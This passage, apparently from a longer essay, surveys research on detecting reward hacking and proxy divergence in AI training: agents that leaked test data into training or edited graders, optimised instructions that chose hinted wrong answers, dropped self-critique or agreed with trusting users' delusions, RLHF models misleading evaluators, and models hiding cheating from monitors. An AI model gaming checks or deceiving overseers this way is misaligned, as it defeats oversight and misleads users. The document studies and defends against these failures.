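Rare faults are hard to count reliably, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had two people label the same 120 items. The two agreed on 111 of them, or 92.5%. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.85. In one group of 15 items, however, one person found a single instance and the other found four. They agreed on 12 of the 15, but they would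 have agreed on about 70% by chance, so kappa was only 0.33.

When two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is a minimum for the number of errors they made. The true number could be higher, because two raters who both mistake confidence for correctness will agree and both be wrong.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used blind review to check SWE-bench Verified, a version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench that people had screened for unfair tests. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025, without being told where any patch came from. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

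Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the models' average pass rate on the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than their corrected acceptance rate and 34.9 points higher than their uncorrected rate.

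The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which matters to a project but doesn't stop a program from working. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem, which are failures the tests were supposed to catch.

As with Yang and colleagues' two judges, a constant gap between pass rates and acceptance rates could just mean that the tests are lenient, whereas divergence should widen the gap as models get better at passing them. METR found that pass rates rose faster than acceptance rates by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. There is therefore strong evidence that the tests are lenient but only weak evidence that they have diverged.

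The comparison also puts the models at some disadvantage. They had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects had accepted them.

### Reading the process

A finished product may contain no trace of how someone made it. Li and colleagues describe an agent that added the test data to its training data, repeating it up to ten times. Another edited the grading program to report its best result instead of its average. Both agents finished with high scores, and an inspector would have to read the commands they ran to find out why.

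To measure how well language models can inspect these long transcripts, Li and colleagues built HackBench, a set of 169 runs in which AI agents cheated, or were made to appear to cheat, while doing machine-learning research. In 41 runs, the agent cheated of its own accord. In the other 128, a language model inserted cheating commands into a real transcript and adjusted the later output to match. Two other models audited the insertions, and people settled their disagreements. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is cheating.

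A monitor, in this case a language model, reads the transcript and lists the commands it considers to be cheating. Precision is the share of the listed commands that really are cheating, and recall is the share of the cheating commands that the monitor listed. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. If a run contains one cheating command and the monitor lists it along with two innocent ones, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

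Li and colleagues calculated each score for every run, on a scale from 0 to 100, and then averaged it across runs. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88, with a precision of 69.68 and a recall of 72.64, so on average it missed more than a quarter of the cheating commands in a run. Meta's Muse Wonder had an F1 score of 61.47, and the other six models scored below 53. GLM-5.2 did worst, at 32.33, even though it had inserted the artificial cheating.

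These scores may understate how useful the monitors are, because an inspector who only has to pick out suspicious runs has an easier task than one who must name the exact command. But HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one. The 41 natural cases may also be easier to detect than average. Li and colleagues found the candidates by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen transcripts, so any cheating too subtle for that model to notice was left out.

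Reading seems to work better on short pieces of work. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents self-contained programming problems and found that a language-model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that hidden tests added little. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' monitor detected most cheats on short problems but far fewer on large software projects.

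Recognizing subtle cases also requires knowledge of the task. When METR studied agents competing to train a language model as fast as possible, some froze parts of the model or halted training as soon as it reached the required score. According to Li and colleagues, METR needed the contest's human maintainer to tell these brittle gains from legitimate improvements.

A detector that takes little compute can help inspectors decide what to read. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small neural network on labeled runs to map each run to a point on a sphere. Training moves two points closer together if their runs match on whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated, and whether anyone had told it to cheat. A simple classifier then separates the cheating runs from the honest ones.

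On 690 runs from tasks it hadn't seen in training, the detector caught 83% of the cheats while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest runs. On a slightly easier set of 442 runs, it caught 91%. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge on the same set, caught 71%, also with a 5% false-alarm rate, at an estimated 10,000 times the cost.

Even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose that 100 runs in 10,000 involve cheating. The detector would flag 83 of them, along with 495 honest runs, so only about one flagged run in seven would involve cheating. A flag alone is therefore a poor basis for accusing an agent, but an inspector who reads the flagged runs will find cheating about 14 times as often as one who reads runs at random.

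The detector relies heavily on what the agents wrote about their own work. Without this reasoning text, it caught only 9% of cheats at the same false-alarm rate, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. The detector may also have partly learned to recognise rewritten prose instead of cheating, because a language model had rewritten the reasoning in the cheating runs to remove references to the instruction to cheat, and the honest runs apparently didn't go through this step. When a model rephrased the reasoning in 30 detected cheats in neutral language, without changing any commands, seven escaped detection.

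### Reading the learned strategy

A transcript covers only one case, and a model may never write down a trick that it can carry out without reasoning. Biddulph and Carroll tried to make the whole strategy readable. Reinforcement learning normally changes a model's weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. They left the weights of one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, unchanged and optimised its written instructions, so any strategy the process discovers has to work through text that people can read. Their method, GEPA, runs the model on a batch of tasks and gives the answers and rewards to a more capable model, which writes revised instructions. If the new version earns more reward, GEPA keeps it as a candidate for further revision.

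Biddulph and Carroll tried this on three tasks with flawed rewards. The first used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. On those questions, only the wrong answer earned a reward. In one variant, the hint was a black square next to an option. A sentence in the highest-scoring instructions told the model to choose the marked option because this rule "overrides all facts, logic, and Question text", and the model did so on every question with a hint. Its average reward was 0.89 out of 1, but it would have been only 0.39 if correct answers had been rewarded, a difference that this one sentence was enough to explain.

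In another task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list every reason its chain might be invalid. The grader, also a language model, read these self-criticisms and was more likely to reject a chain with a long list of faults, so the model could score higher by leaving the criticism out. Biddulph and Carroll asked the more capable model to look for such tricks. When GEPA's instructions then made the model leave out criticism frequently, the instructions contained the trick in 93% of the cases where the model used it. Without that request, the figure was 32%, from a single run. Models that learned the same behaviour through reinforcement learning mentioned it in their reasoning about 1% of the time.

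The instructions mention a trick only if the model needs to be told to use it. In an earlier version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions, so there was no need for them to discourage criticism. On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning may therefore find tricks that never appear in the instructions. Biddulph and Carroll partly address this by showing the instruction-writer examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

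A reader who lacks context can miss a trick even when it is written in plain English. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove the reward hacking from the word-chain instructions. Its edits reduced the rate of hacking from 47% to 25% when they described the trick to it, but only to 43% when they gave it just a general definition of reward hacking. The model had left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to anyone who doesn't know that every user had asked for a critique.

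### When the work is optimised to impress

The main objection to inspection is that the inspector's impression is also a proxy. Training that rewards work for impressing people may produce work whose faults are harder to find. In the word-chain task, the model made its answers more convincing to the grader by removing what best helped the user see the answers' weaknesses.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the objection with human inspectors. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers recruited expert evaluators to judge a model's answers from before and after this training. The tasks were reading questions and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, so the researchers knew which answers were wrong even when the evaluators didn't.

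They found that approval rose out of proportion to correctness, and that people became more likely to accept wrong answers. They measured the second effect only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly. Otherwise, training might have seemed to make answers more deceptive merely because the model had learned to answer the easy questions and its remaining mistakes were on harder ones, where mistakes are more difficult to spot.

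In the remaining task in Biddulph and Carroll's study, a model could learn to mislead only some inspectors. Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and summaries of their past conversations indicated whether they trusted AI or were sceptical of it. The reward favoured agreeing with trusting users and giving sceptical ones sensible answers. One set of optimised instructions had the model identify the type of user before answering, and it then agreed with 92% of the trusting users' delusions. A professional tester who checked every claim would have seen the sensible answers and found nothing wrong.

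Keeping the inspectors' verdicts out of training reduces this problem but may not remove it. If the inspectors share the weaknesses of the people whose judgements shaped the reward, training will exploit those weaknesses too, as with the two interviewers who overrated confident talkers. It helps if inspectors do something the original raters did not, such as running a program on new inputs or looking up the sources an answer cites. peralice had to compare Fable 5.2's plausible descriptions of its solutions with the code before the cheating became clear.

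Optimisation can also undermine checks on how the work was done. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reading a model's written reasoning can expose reward hacking, but that this method is fragile if training penalises the model for what the monitor finds. The model can then get more reward by cheating without mentioning it.

The objection weakens favourable verdicts much more than unfavourable ones, because training for approval rewards a model for hiding faults but not for faking them. A sorting function that contains only three stored answers is faulty however well it is presented. But if an inspector finds nothing wrong with a function, it may be sound or its fault may be well hidden.

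### Detectors that use internal states

Someone who distrusts what a model writes might measure what happens inside it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, built a reward model that reads the hidden states of the model it is training, the lists of numbers that the model computes while processing each answer. They did this because hidden states are related to human preferences. In the deeper layers, two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states, on average, than two answers with different labels.

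Discovering this relationship required labels, which came from earlier judgements of the answers. If the judges had preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the same analysis would have linked certain hidden states to confidence, and a detector based on it would have repeated their error.

As training changes the model, Huang and colleagues keep updating the reward model without collecting new labels. For each question, they treat the answer with the highest reward score as better than the one with the lowest. This helps the reward model keep up with changes in the hidden states, and improved win rates by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points on a dialogue benchmark. But if the reward model has ranked a bad answer above a good one, the update will strengthen the mistake.

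The small network in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* depends on labels in the same way. Such detectors can apply existing judgements to far more cases than people could read, and may recognise close variants of known failures. They are least reliable on failures unlike any already judged, and those failures are the reason it is worthwhile for people to read the work without a form.

### Testing what an inspector notices

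An inspector's impression can supply a hypothesis for other methods to test, even if it doesn't settle whether a proxy has diverged. The hypothesis has to be specific, such as "the model agrees with users who are wrong" rather than "the model feels slightly off." Researchers can then write known-answer questions in which the user states a false belief, and count how often the old and new models go along with it. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Those tests should catch the same fault next time even if no inspector notices it.

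Another way to test a hypothesis is to remove the suspected cause. Biddulph and Carroll cut the sentences that described reward hacking from the optimised instructions and ran the model again. The hacking rate fell and the true reward rose, which is good evidence that those sentences had caused the hacking. Similarly, if a coding agent's score drops after its developers delete the edit history from the test environments, the agent had probably been using the history.

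An oddity found by inspection should be tested on new cases. Suppose an inspector compares high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and lists 20 oddities, none of which is related to the score. If the oddities are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ between the two groups at the 5% significance level. The inspector should therefore define the most promising oddity in writing and have raters who don't know the scores look for it in a fresh set of answers. If it is just as common in the low-scoring answers, it may still be a fault, but it is unlikely to be what raises the score.

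## Triangulation across different methods

Hidden tests, expert readers and known-answer cases can each be wrong about whether a proxy has diverged. But if they are prone to different errors, it would be a coincidence for them all to give the same wrong answer. This argument for triangulation is weaker if something besides the target could make the measures agree, as optimisation pressure can.

### The argument from coincidence

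In 1913 Jean Perrin published a table of more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number. Some were his own, from jiggling particles, and others came from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky and the decay of radium. The values ranged from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10^23. If molecules didn't exist, there would be no reason for the colour of the sky and the decay of radium to lead to nearly the same number, and many of the remaining sceptics about molecules were persuaded.

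Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when each method could have given many other answers. If three methods with no connection to the target are each equally likely to give any of ten values, all three will match by chance one time in 100. But a check on a proxy often has only two possible results, "fine" or "diverged". If those are equally likely, three unconnected checks will match one time in four. It is therefore better to compare amounts than verdicts. If an exam, an interview and later coursework all imply that pupils solve about 10% more algebra problems than last year's, that is stronger evidence than three reports that their algebra "improved".

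The philosopher William Wimsatt generalised this reasoning in 1981. He called a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of measuring or deriving it. He recommended working out how far the agreement extends and explaining any method that fails to agree. He also warned about results that only look robust. For example, a series of mathematical models in biology implied that natural selection between groups of organisms has little effect on evolution. The models seemed to confirm one another until Michael Wade found that they shared simplifying assumptions, which would bias any model that used them against group selection.

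### Separating the trait from the method

Two questionnaires may both rate someone as anxious because the person is anxious, or because the person tends to answer "yes" on questionnaires. To help separate these explanations, the psychologists Donald Campbell, after whom Campbell's law is named, and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

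Here is an invented example in which a human expert and an AI judge both rate a model's answers for accuracy and clarity:

| | Expert: accuracy | Expert: clarity | AI judge: accuracy | AI judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: accuracy | 0.73 | | | |
| Expert: clarity | 0.25 | 0.73 | | |
| AI judge: accuracy | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.85 | |
| AI judge: clarity | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.85 |

The figures on the diagonal are reliabilities, the correlations between two ratings of the same trait by the same rater. The expert's and the AI judge's ratings of the same trait correlate at 0.48, which is evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires ratings of different traits to correlate at less than 0.48. The AI judge fails that test because its ratings of accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.58.

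The numbers come from a simple model. In the AI judge's ratings, 36% of the variance comes from the trait and 49% from an overall impression of the answer, which might depend on its length. For the expert, the figures are 64% and 9%. If accuracy and clarity themselves correlate at 0.25, the correlation between the AI judge's two ratings is

0.36 × 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.58,

nearly all of it from the overall impression. The AI judge is also more reliable than the expert, because a preference for long answers is consistent too.

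A developer could recalculate the matrix during training. If the AI judge's two ratings become more correlated with each other but agree less with the expert's, training is probably improving the impression answers make. The matrix can also expose some biases the expert and the AI judge share. If both rate long answers higher on everything, the correlations of 0.12 will rise. But if both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, only their agreement about accuracy will rise, as it would if both had become better at recognising accurate answers.

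Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied convergent and discriminant validity to AI benchmarks. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the attribute it is said to measure. If mathematics benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models' scores on two of them should correlate more strongly than their scores on a mathematics benchmark and a history benchmark. Kearns used 4,395 models' scores on 19 sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, with subjects ranging from sarcasm to logical deduction. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the model's size predicted.

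Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlations. The standard method found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the sets of questions shared. This factor rose with model size, and Kearns concluded it was largely a proxy for size. A new statistical model, which included size and assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, found three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

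I doubt that including size removed the dominant factor, because a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The new model predicted scores on unseen sets of questions with a smaller average error than an earlier method, but the difference was not statistically significant. A more basic limit is that all 19 sets used multiple-choice questions, so the study measured many traits with only one method. If some models were better at exploiting multiple-choice questions, they would score higher on every set, and these correlations couldn't separate that skill from general ability.

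### How a shared flaw changes the odds

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a proxy has diverged. The developer has three methods of checking, each of which reports "fine" with probability 0.9 if all is well and 0.3 if the proxy has diverged. By Bayes' theorem, one "fine" report reduces the chance of divergence to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. If the methods err independently, three "fine" reports reduce it to

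0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.9³) = 0.027 / 0.756 = 3.6%.

Now suppose that, if the proxy has diverged, there is a 20% chance that the optimiser has found a flaw common to all three methods, so that all of them report "fine". The probability of three "fine" reports from a diverged proxy is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.027, or about 0.222, and the chance of divergence after seeing them is

0.222 / (0.222 + 0.729) = 23%.

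This is barely better than the 25% chance of divergence that remains after one "fine" result. Part of the change comes from each method now being more likely to miss divergence on its own. But even if we keep each method's overall chance of missing divergence at 30%, three "fine" results still leave a 22% chance of divergence.

Adding methods with the same flaw eventually makes their agreement suspicious, because sound methods sometimes raise false alarms. Even if the proxy had not diverged, 20 methods would all report "fine" only 12% of the time. A fourth "fine" report from a method with the flaw raises the chance of divergence slightly, from 23% to 24%, and after 20 unanimous reports it is 62%. A fourth method without the flaw is much more useful. If it also reports "fine", the chance of divergence falls from 23% to 9%.

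### The dispute over robustness

Some philosophers doubt that agreement among methods is as strong evidence as it is often taken to be. Jacob Stegenga objects that defenders of triangulation choose historical cases in which the methods agreed, whereas in practice different methods often give conflicting results. In the example above, with independent errors, two reports of "fine" and one of "diverged" leave a 44% chance of divergence, close to the developer's initial estimate. Stegenga also questions what it means for methods to be independent and how anyone could establish that they are. Two methods may use different equipment and theories and still tend to fail on the same cases.

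Robert Hudson goes further in his 2014 book *Seeing Things*, denying that the most famous successes credited to robustness depended on it. On his reading, Perrin relied mainly on his experiments with emulsions and used their result to judge the other methods. Hudson also objects that probabilistic arguments for triangulation attribute the agreement between methods to the reliability of every method. If we already have good reason to trust one method, we can use that one, and if we don't, it is unclear why several doubtful methods should be better.

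*Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) defends triangulation for researchers who don't know which method to trust. Its example is W. E. B. Du Bois's 1899 study of Black households in Philadelphia. Du Bois estimated each family's income from what the family told him, the usual pay for its members' occupations, the working time they said they had lost, and the appearance of the home. He had doubts about all four sources and based each estimate on at least three.

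Heesen and colleagues treat this as a vote, in which the researcher accepts the most common answer and breaks ties at random. Suppose there are four possible income brackets and three methods. One method is always right and the other two guess at random, but the researcher doesn't know which one is right. Picking a method at random gives the right answer 50% of the time, while voting gives it 56%. Heesen and colleagues prove that voting is never worse than picking at random in this kind of case, however many methods and answers there are. This answers Hudson, since the result holds even when most of the methods are worthless, and it partly answers Stegenga, since it covers disagreement as well as agreement.

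The advantage can be tiny, however. If the one informative method is right only a third of the time, voting is right 28.5% of the time and picking at random is right 27.8% of the time. Trpin, in *Against methodological gambling*, also objects that voting forces the researcher to gamble when the methods disagree, and argues that a researcher who doesn't know which method to trust has a higher expected utility from withholding judgement in those cases. This seems the better advice for a developer who can delay a release, since a disagreement is a reason to find out which method is wrong.

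Optimisation also undermines the defence, because an optimiser can find outputs that fool several methods more often than not without anyone realising. Heesen and colleagues assume that a method can do no worse than guess, because anyone could learn from a method that was usually wrong by betting against it. That requires knowing that the method is usually wrong. If each of three methods independently misses a bad output 60% of the time, the majority misses it about 65% of the time, and adding more such methods makes the majority worse. Heesen and colleagues leave open how much correlated error triangulation can tolerate.

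Jonah Schupbach gives a more specific account of independence, in which a new method adds support when it can eliminate a rival explanation of the agreement so far. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen grains jiggling in water. More observations of pollen would not have ruled out that the particles moved because they came from something alive, so Brown tried powdered glass and rock, which jiggled too. He used the same microscope and procedure, but changing the material eliminated that explanation.

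This account seems to me the most useful for detecting divergence. Suppose a reward model and human raters both rate a model's new answers higher, and a possible rival explanation is that both give longer answers higher ratings. Asking a second group of raters would not test this explanation, even if they had never met the first group, but asking the same raters to compare answers of equal length would. The account's weakness is that someone has to think of the rival explanation first.

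### Ways of satisfying a measure without the target

Du Bois's four methods differ in design, but at least two of them depended on what families told him. If the city had taxed families according to his estimates, a family could have lowered both of those estimates by understating its earnings and exaggerating its lost working time in the same conversation. The two methods would then have been wrong together, even though neither method had changed. The family would have found it much harder to change its rent or furniture.

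Under optimisation pressure, methods need to be independent in the sense that an output that scores well on one without meeting the target is unlikely to do the same on the others. Designing the methods differently helps only to the extent that it achieves this. Correlations between methods from before the pressure began are a poor guide, because they reflect errors that arose by accident. An optimiser searches for high-scoring outputs, so it will tend to find those that exploit any flaw the methods share.

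The theorem Neth discusses for a single proxy also applies to a combination of proxies. Neth describes a department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. Suppose the department switches to a score that combines publications, citations and downloads. If originality affects none of the three, the combined score still omits it. With limited resources, maximising the score pushes originality to its minimum, just as maximising the publication count did. A fourth measure would help only if it depended on something the other three leave out.

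A developer choosing methods for checking a coding agent could list the ways a bad program might pass each one. A program that stores the expected answers may pass the unit tests, but an AI reviewer who reads the code should notice. Persuasive comments may fool the reviewer but can't make a test pass, so the two methods complement each other. However, if the tests and the reviewer's instructions are based on the same mistaken specification, a program that follows it will pass both checks. Deliberately building bad programs like these and checking them with both methods tests whether the methods fail independently more directly than comparing how they work.

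Measures can also share a flaw because they share an input. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses tests in which one AI system plays a customer and another tries to help. If the simulated customer behaves unlike real ones, several raters may agree perfectly about the conversation but still be judging a distorted input. In one study Caban cites, agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and adding more raters would not have reduced this error.

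### Panels of reward models and AI judges

AI developers have tried to apply triangulation automatically, by training a model against an ensemble of several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, a larger "gold" model stood in for human judgement. Coste and colleagues tried averaging the five scores, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

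reward = mean score − λ × variance of the scores,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

When a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers and the ensemble picked one, the gold score didn't drop with either the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. It did drop with simple averaging when a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong. With reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent a drop. These results are encouraging, but the gold model was again the target by definition, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when every reward model learns a mistake that human raters make.

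Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then built five reward models from each. Ensembles that combined reward models from different language models worked best. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the answers they picked above the starting model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from a single language model and 85.3% for individual reward models.

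However, some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers containing lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Rewarding summaries for quality doubled their length, while rewarding them for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training produced answers very different from any the raters had judged, and that all the reward models made the same mistake on them.

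Their results also illustrate the value of an evaluator trained on different data. A general-purpose language model that had not seen the ensembles' preference data detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which had been trained on it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model against one reward model, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its answers. Falling agreement is therefore a useful warning that the optimiser is exploiting a flaw peculiar to one measure, but steady agreement is much weaker evidence that the measures still track the target.

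*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains why, by analyzing reward models drawn independently from one training process. As the ensemble grows, training a language model against its average gives nearly the same result as training against the average reward over all the reward models the process could produce. The ensemble recovers the true reward if that average is correct, but if the process has a systematic bias, a larger ensemble only makes the language model learn the bias more exactly.

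Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much error averaging leaves behind. If each of J judges has an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the error variance to 60% of what one judge has, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal the error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so the disagreement penalty is zero in both.

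Judges from different developers share more error than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

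With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge's 71.8%.

Some of this shared error may come from the reference measure. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many items on which people were divided. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in a reference looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, because it affects every comparison with the reference. The true number of independent votes could therefore be higher than 2.2.

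A panel with few independent votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labels for online shopping, estimates that its 21 configurations of AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Adding a judge from a new family is therefore more useful than adding another version of a model already on the panel, although a correlation of 0.34 is still high.

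Neither study trained a model against its panel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) did, using four evaluators from different model families, including the model being trained. The model solved school mathematics problems, and its reward depended on how strongly the evaluators favoured the answer "Yes" when asked whether its solution was correct. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. In runs with a single evaluator, the model learned to write empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With four, it again found formulaic arguments that most of them accepted.

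A small number of known answers worked better than the additional evaluators. In runs with one evaluator, including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse, and accuracy declined only slightly. On those problems, the evaluator could compare the solution with the answer instead of relying on how convincing the solution sounded.

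## Calculating each measure's error from three measures

Triangulation treats agreement between measures as evidence about the target. The size of their disagreements is also useful, because it depends on how inaccurate each measure is. If three measures have independent errors, we can calculate the size of each one's error without knowing the true value of anything they measured. A developer who repeats the calculation during training could see whether one measure's error is growing.

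### Three clocks and no correct time

A laboratory can test a clock only by comparing it with other clocks, which have errors of their own. *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator* (Gray and Allan, 1974) showed how to separate those errors, using a method that became known as the three-cornered hat.

Write T for the true value and e₁ and e₂ for the errors of two clocks. The readings are X₁ = T + e₁ and X₂ = T + e₂, and their difference is

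X₁ − X₂ = e₁ − e₂.

Subtracting one measure from the other cancels out the true value. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two error variances, v₁ + v₂.

Two clocks are not enough to calculate each clock's error, because they give one equation with two unknowns. If the difference between their readings has a variance of 3, the error variances could be 1 and 2, 1.5 each, or 0 and 3. More readings would give a more precise estimate of the total but wouldn't show how much of it comes from each clock.

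A third clock adds one unknown and two equations. If d₁₂ is the variance of the difference between clocks 1 and 2, and so on, then

d₁₂ = v₁ + v₂, d₁₃ = v₁ + v₃, d₂₃ = v₂ + v₃.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

v₁ = (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃) / 2,

and the other two error variances follow in the same way. If the difference variances are 3, 4 and 5, then v₁ = (3 + 4 − 5)/2 = 1, v₂ = (3 + 5 − 4)/2 = 2 and v₃ = (4 + 5 − 3)/2 = 3.

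None of the three clocks has to be good. Gray and Allan simulated 800 days of readings from eight atomic clocks, one of which was about ten times as stable as the others from day to day. They estimated the best clock's stability using only the differences between pairs of clocks, and the result was very close to the figure they got by comparing that clock with a perfect one. We can therefore assess a measure using two worse ones, which removes one part of the regress of reference measures.

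The method does need more data than a comparison with the truth. According to a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, estimating the error of one of three equally stable clocks in this way is only as precise as comparing it with a perfect clock using 40% of the data. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, derive the standard error for N readings with normally distributed errors:

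√((2v₁² + v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃) / N).

If the error variances are 1, 2 and 3, the standard error of the estimate of v₁ from N readings is √(13/N). That is 0.36 for 100 readings, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,300 readings.

### When two measures share an error

Gray and Allan didn't regard the assumption of independence as a serious limitation. They reasoned that a clock important enough to test would probably have been well isolated from the others. Measures of learning or of a program's quality aren't isolated from one another in this way.

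Suppose that the errors of the first two measures have a covariance of c. The part of the error that they share cancels when we subtract one from the other, just as the true value does, so d₁₂ falls to v₁ + v₂ − 2c. The formulas then return v₁ − c, v₂ − c and v₃ + c. With true error variances of 1, 2 and 3, the estimates are:

| Covariance of the first two errors | First measure | Second measure | Third measure |
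|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

With a covariance of 0.9, the first measure looks almost perfect and the third looks worse than it is. Someone who trusted these numbers would rely more on the two measures that share a flaw and might discard the one without it. With a covariance of 1.2, the first measure's estimated error variance is negative. A variance can't be negative, so at least one assumption must be wrong or the sample must be too small.

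NIST's handbook treats a negative variance as a sign that the method is failing, and lists three possible causes: too little data, clocks of very different quality, and correlated errors. In *Characterization of Frequency Standard Instability by Estimation of Their Covariance Matrix*, Tavella and Premoli found negative variances for three commercial atomic clocks that a laboratory in Turin compared daily throughout 1987. All the estimates were positive over periods of up to 10 days, but one of the three was always negative over periods of 30, 60 and 100 days. They attribute this to correlated errors, which other researchers had traced mainly to the clocks' surroundings. A shortage of data may also have contributed, because a year contains few periods of 100 days.

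The warning appears only if the covariance is larger than the smaller of the two error variances. In the example, the two errors would have to correlate at more than 0.71. If the two flawed measures have equal error variances, the warning never appears, because the covariance of their errors can't exceed that variance. Two measures with exactly the same error would each get an estimated error variance of zero.

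Three positive estimates are therefore weak evidence of independence. If the errors can be correlated, there are six unknowns (three variances and three covariances) but only three equations. Tavella and Premoli choose the solution with the least overall correlation that makes every variance positive. Their values are possible, but the true correlations may be much larger. Malkin (2013), in *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors*, makes the same criticism while comparing catalogues of the sky positions of radio sources.

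Adding measures does not make up the shortage of equations either. Zwieback and colleagues prove that with M measures there are always M more unknowns than independent equations.

A fourth measure makes it possible to test for some kinds of shared error. If all four errors are independent, then d₁₂ + d₃₄, d₁₃ + d₂₄ and d₁₄ + d₂₃ should be equal, because each is the sum of the four error variances. Suppose the fourth measure has an error variance of 4 and the first two errors again have a covariance of 0.9. The three sums are then 8.2, 10 and 10. The low sum shows that either the first two measures or the last two share an error, but not which pair. If all four measures share a flaw to the same degree, the sums are equal again and the test can't detect the flaw.

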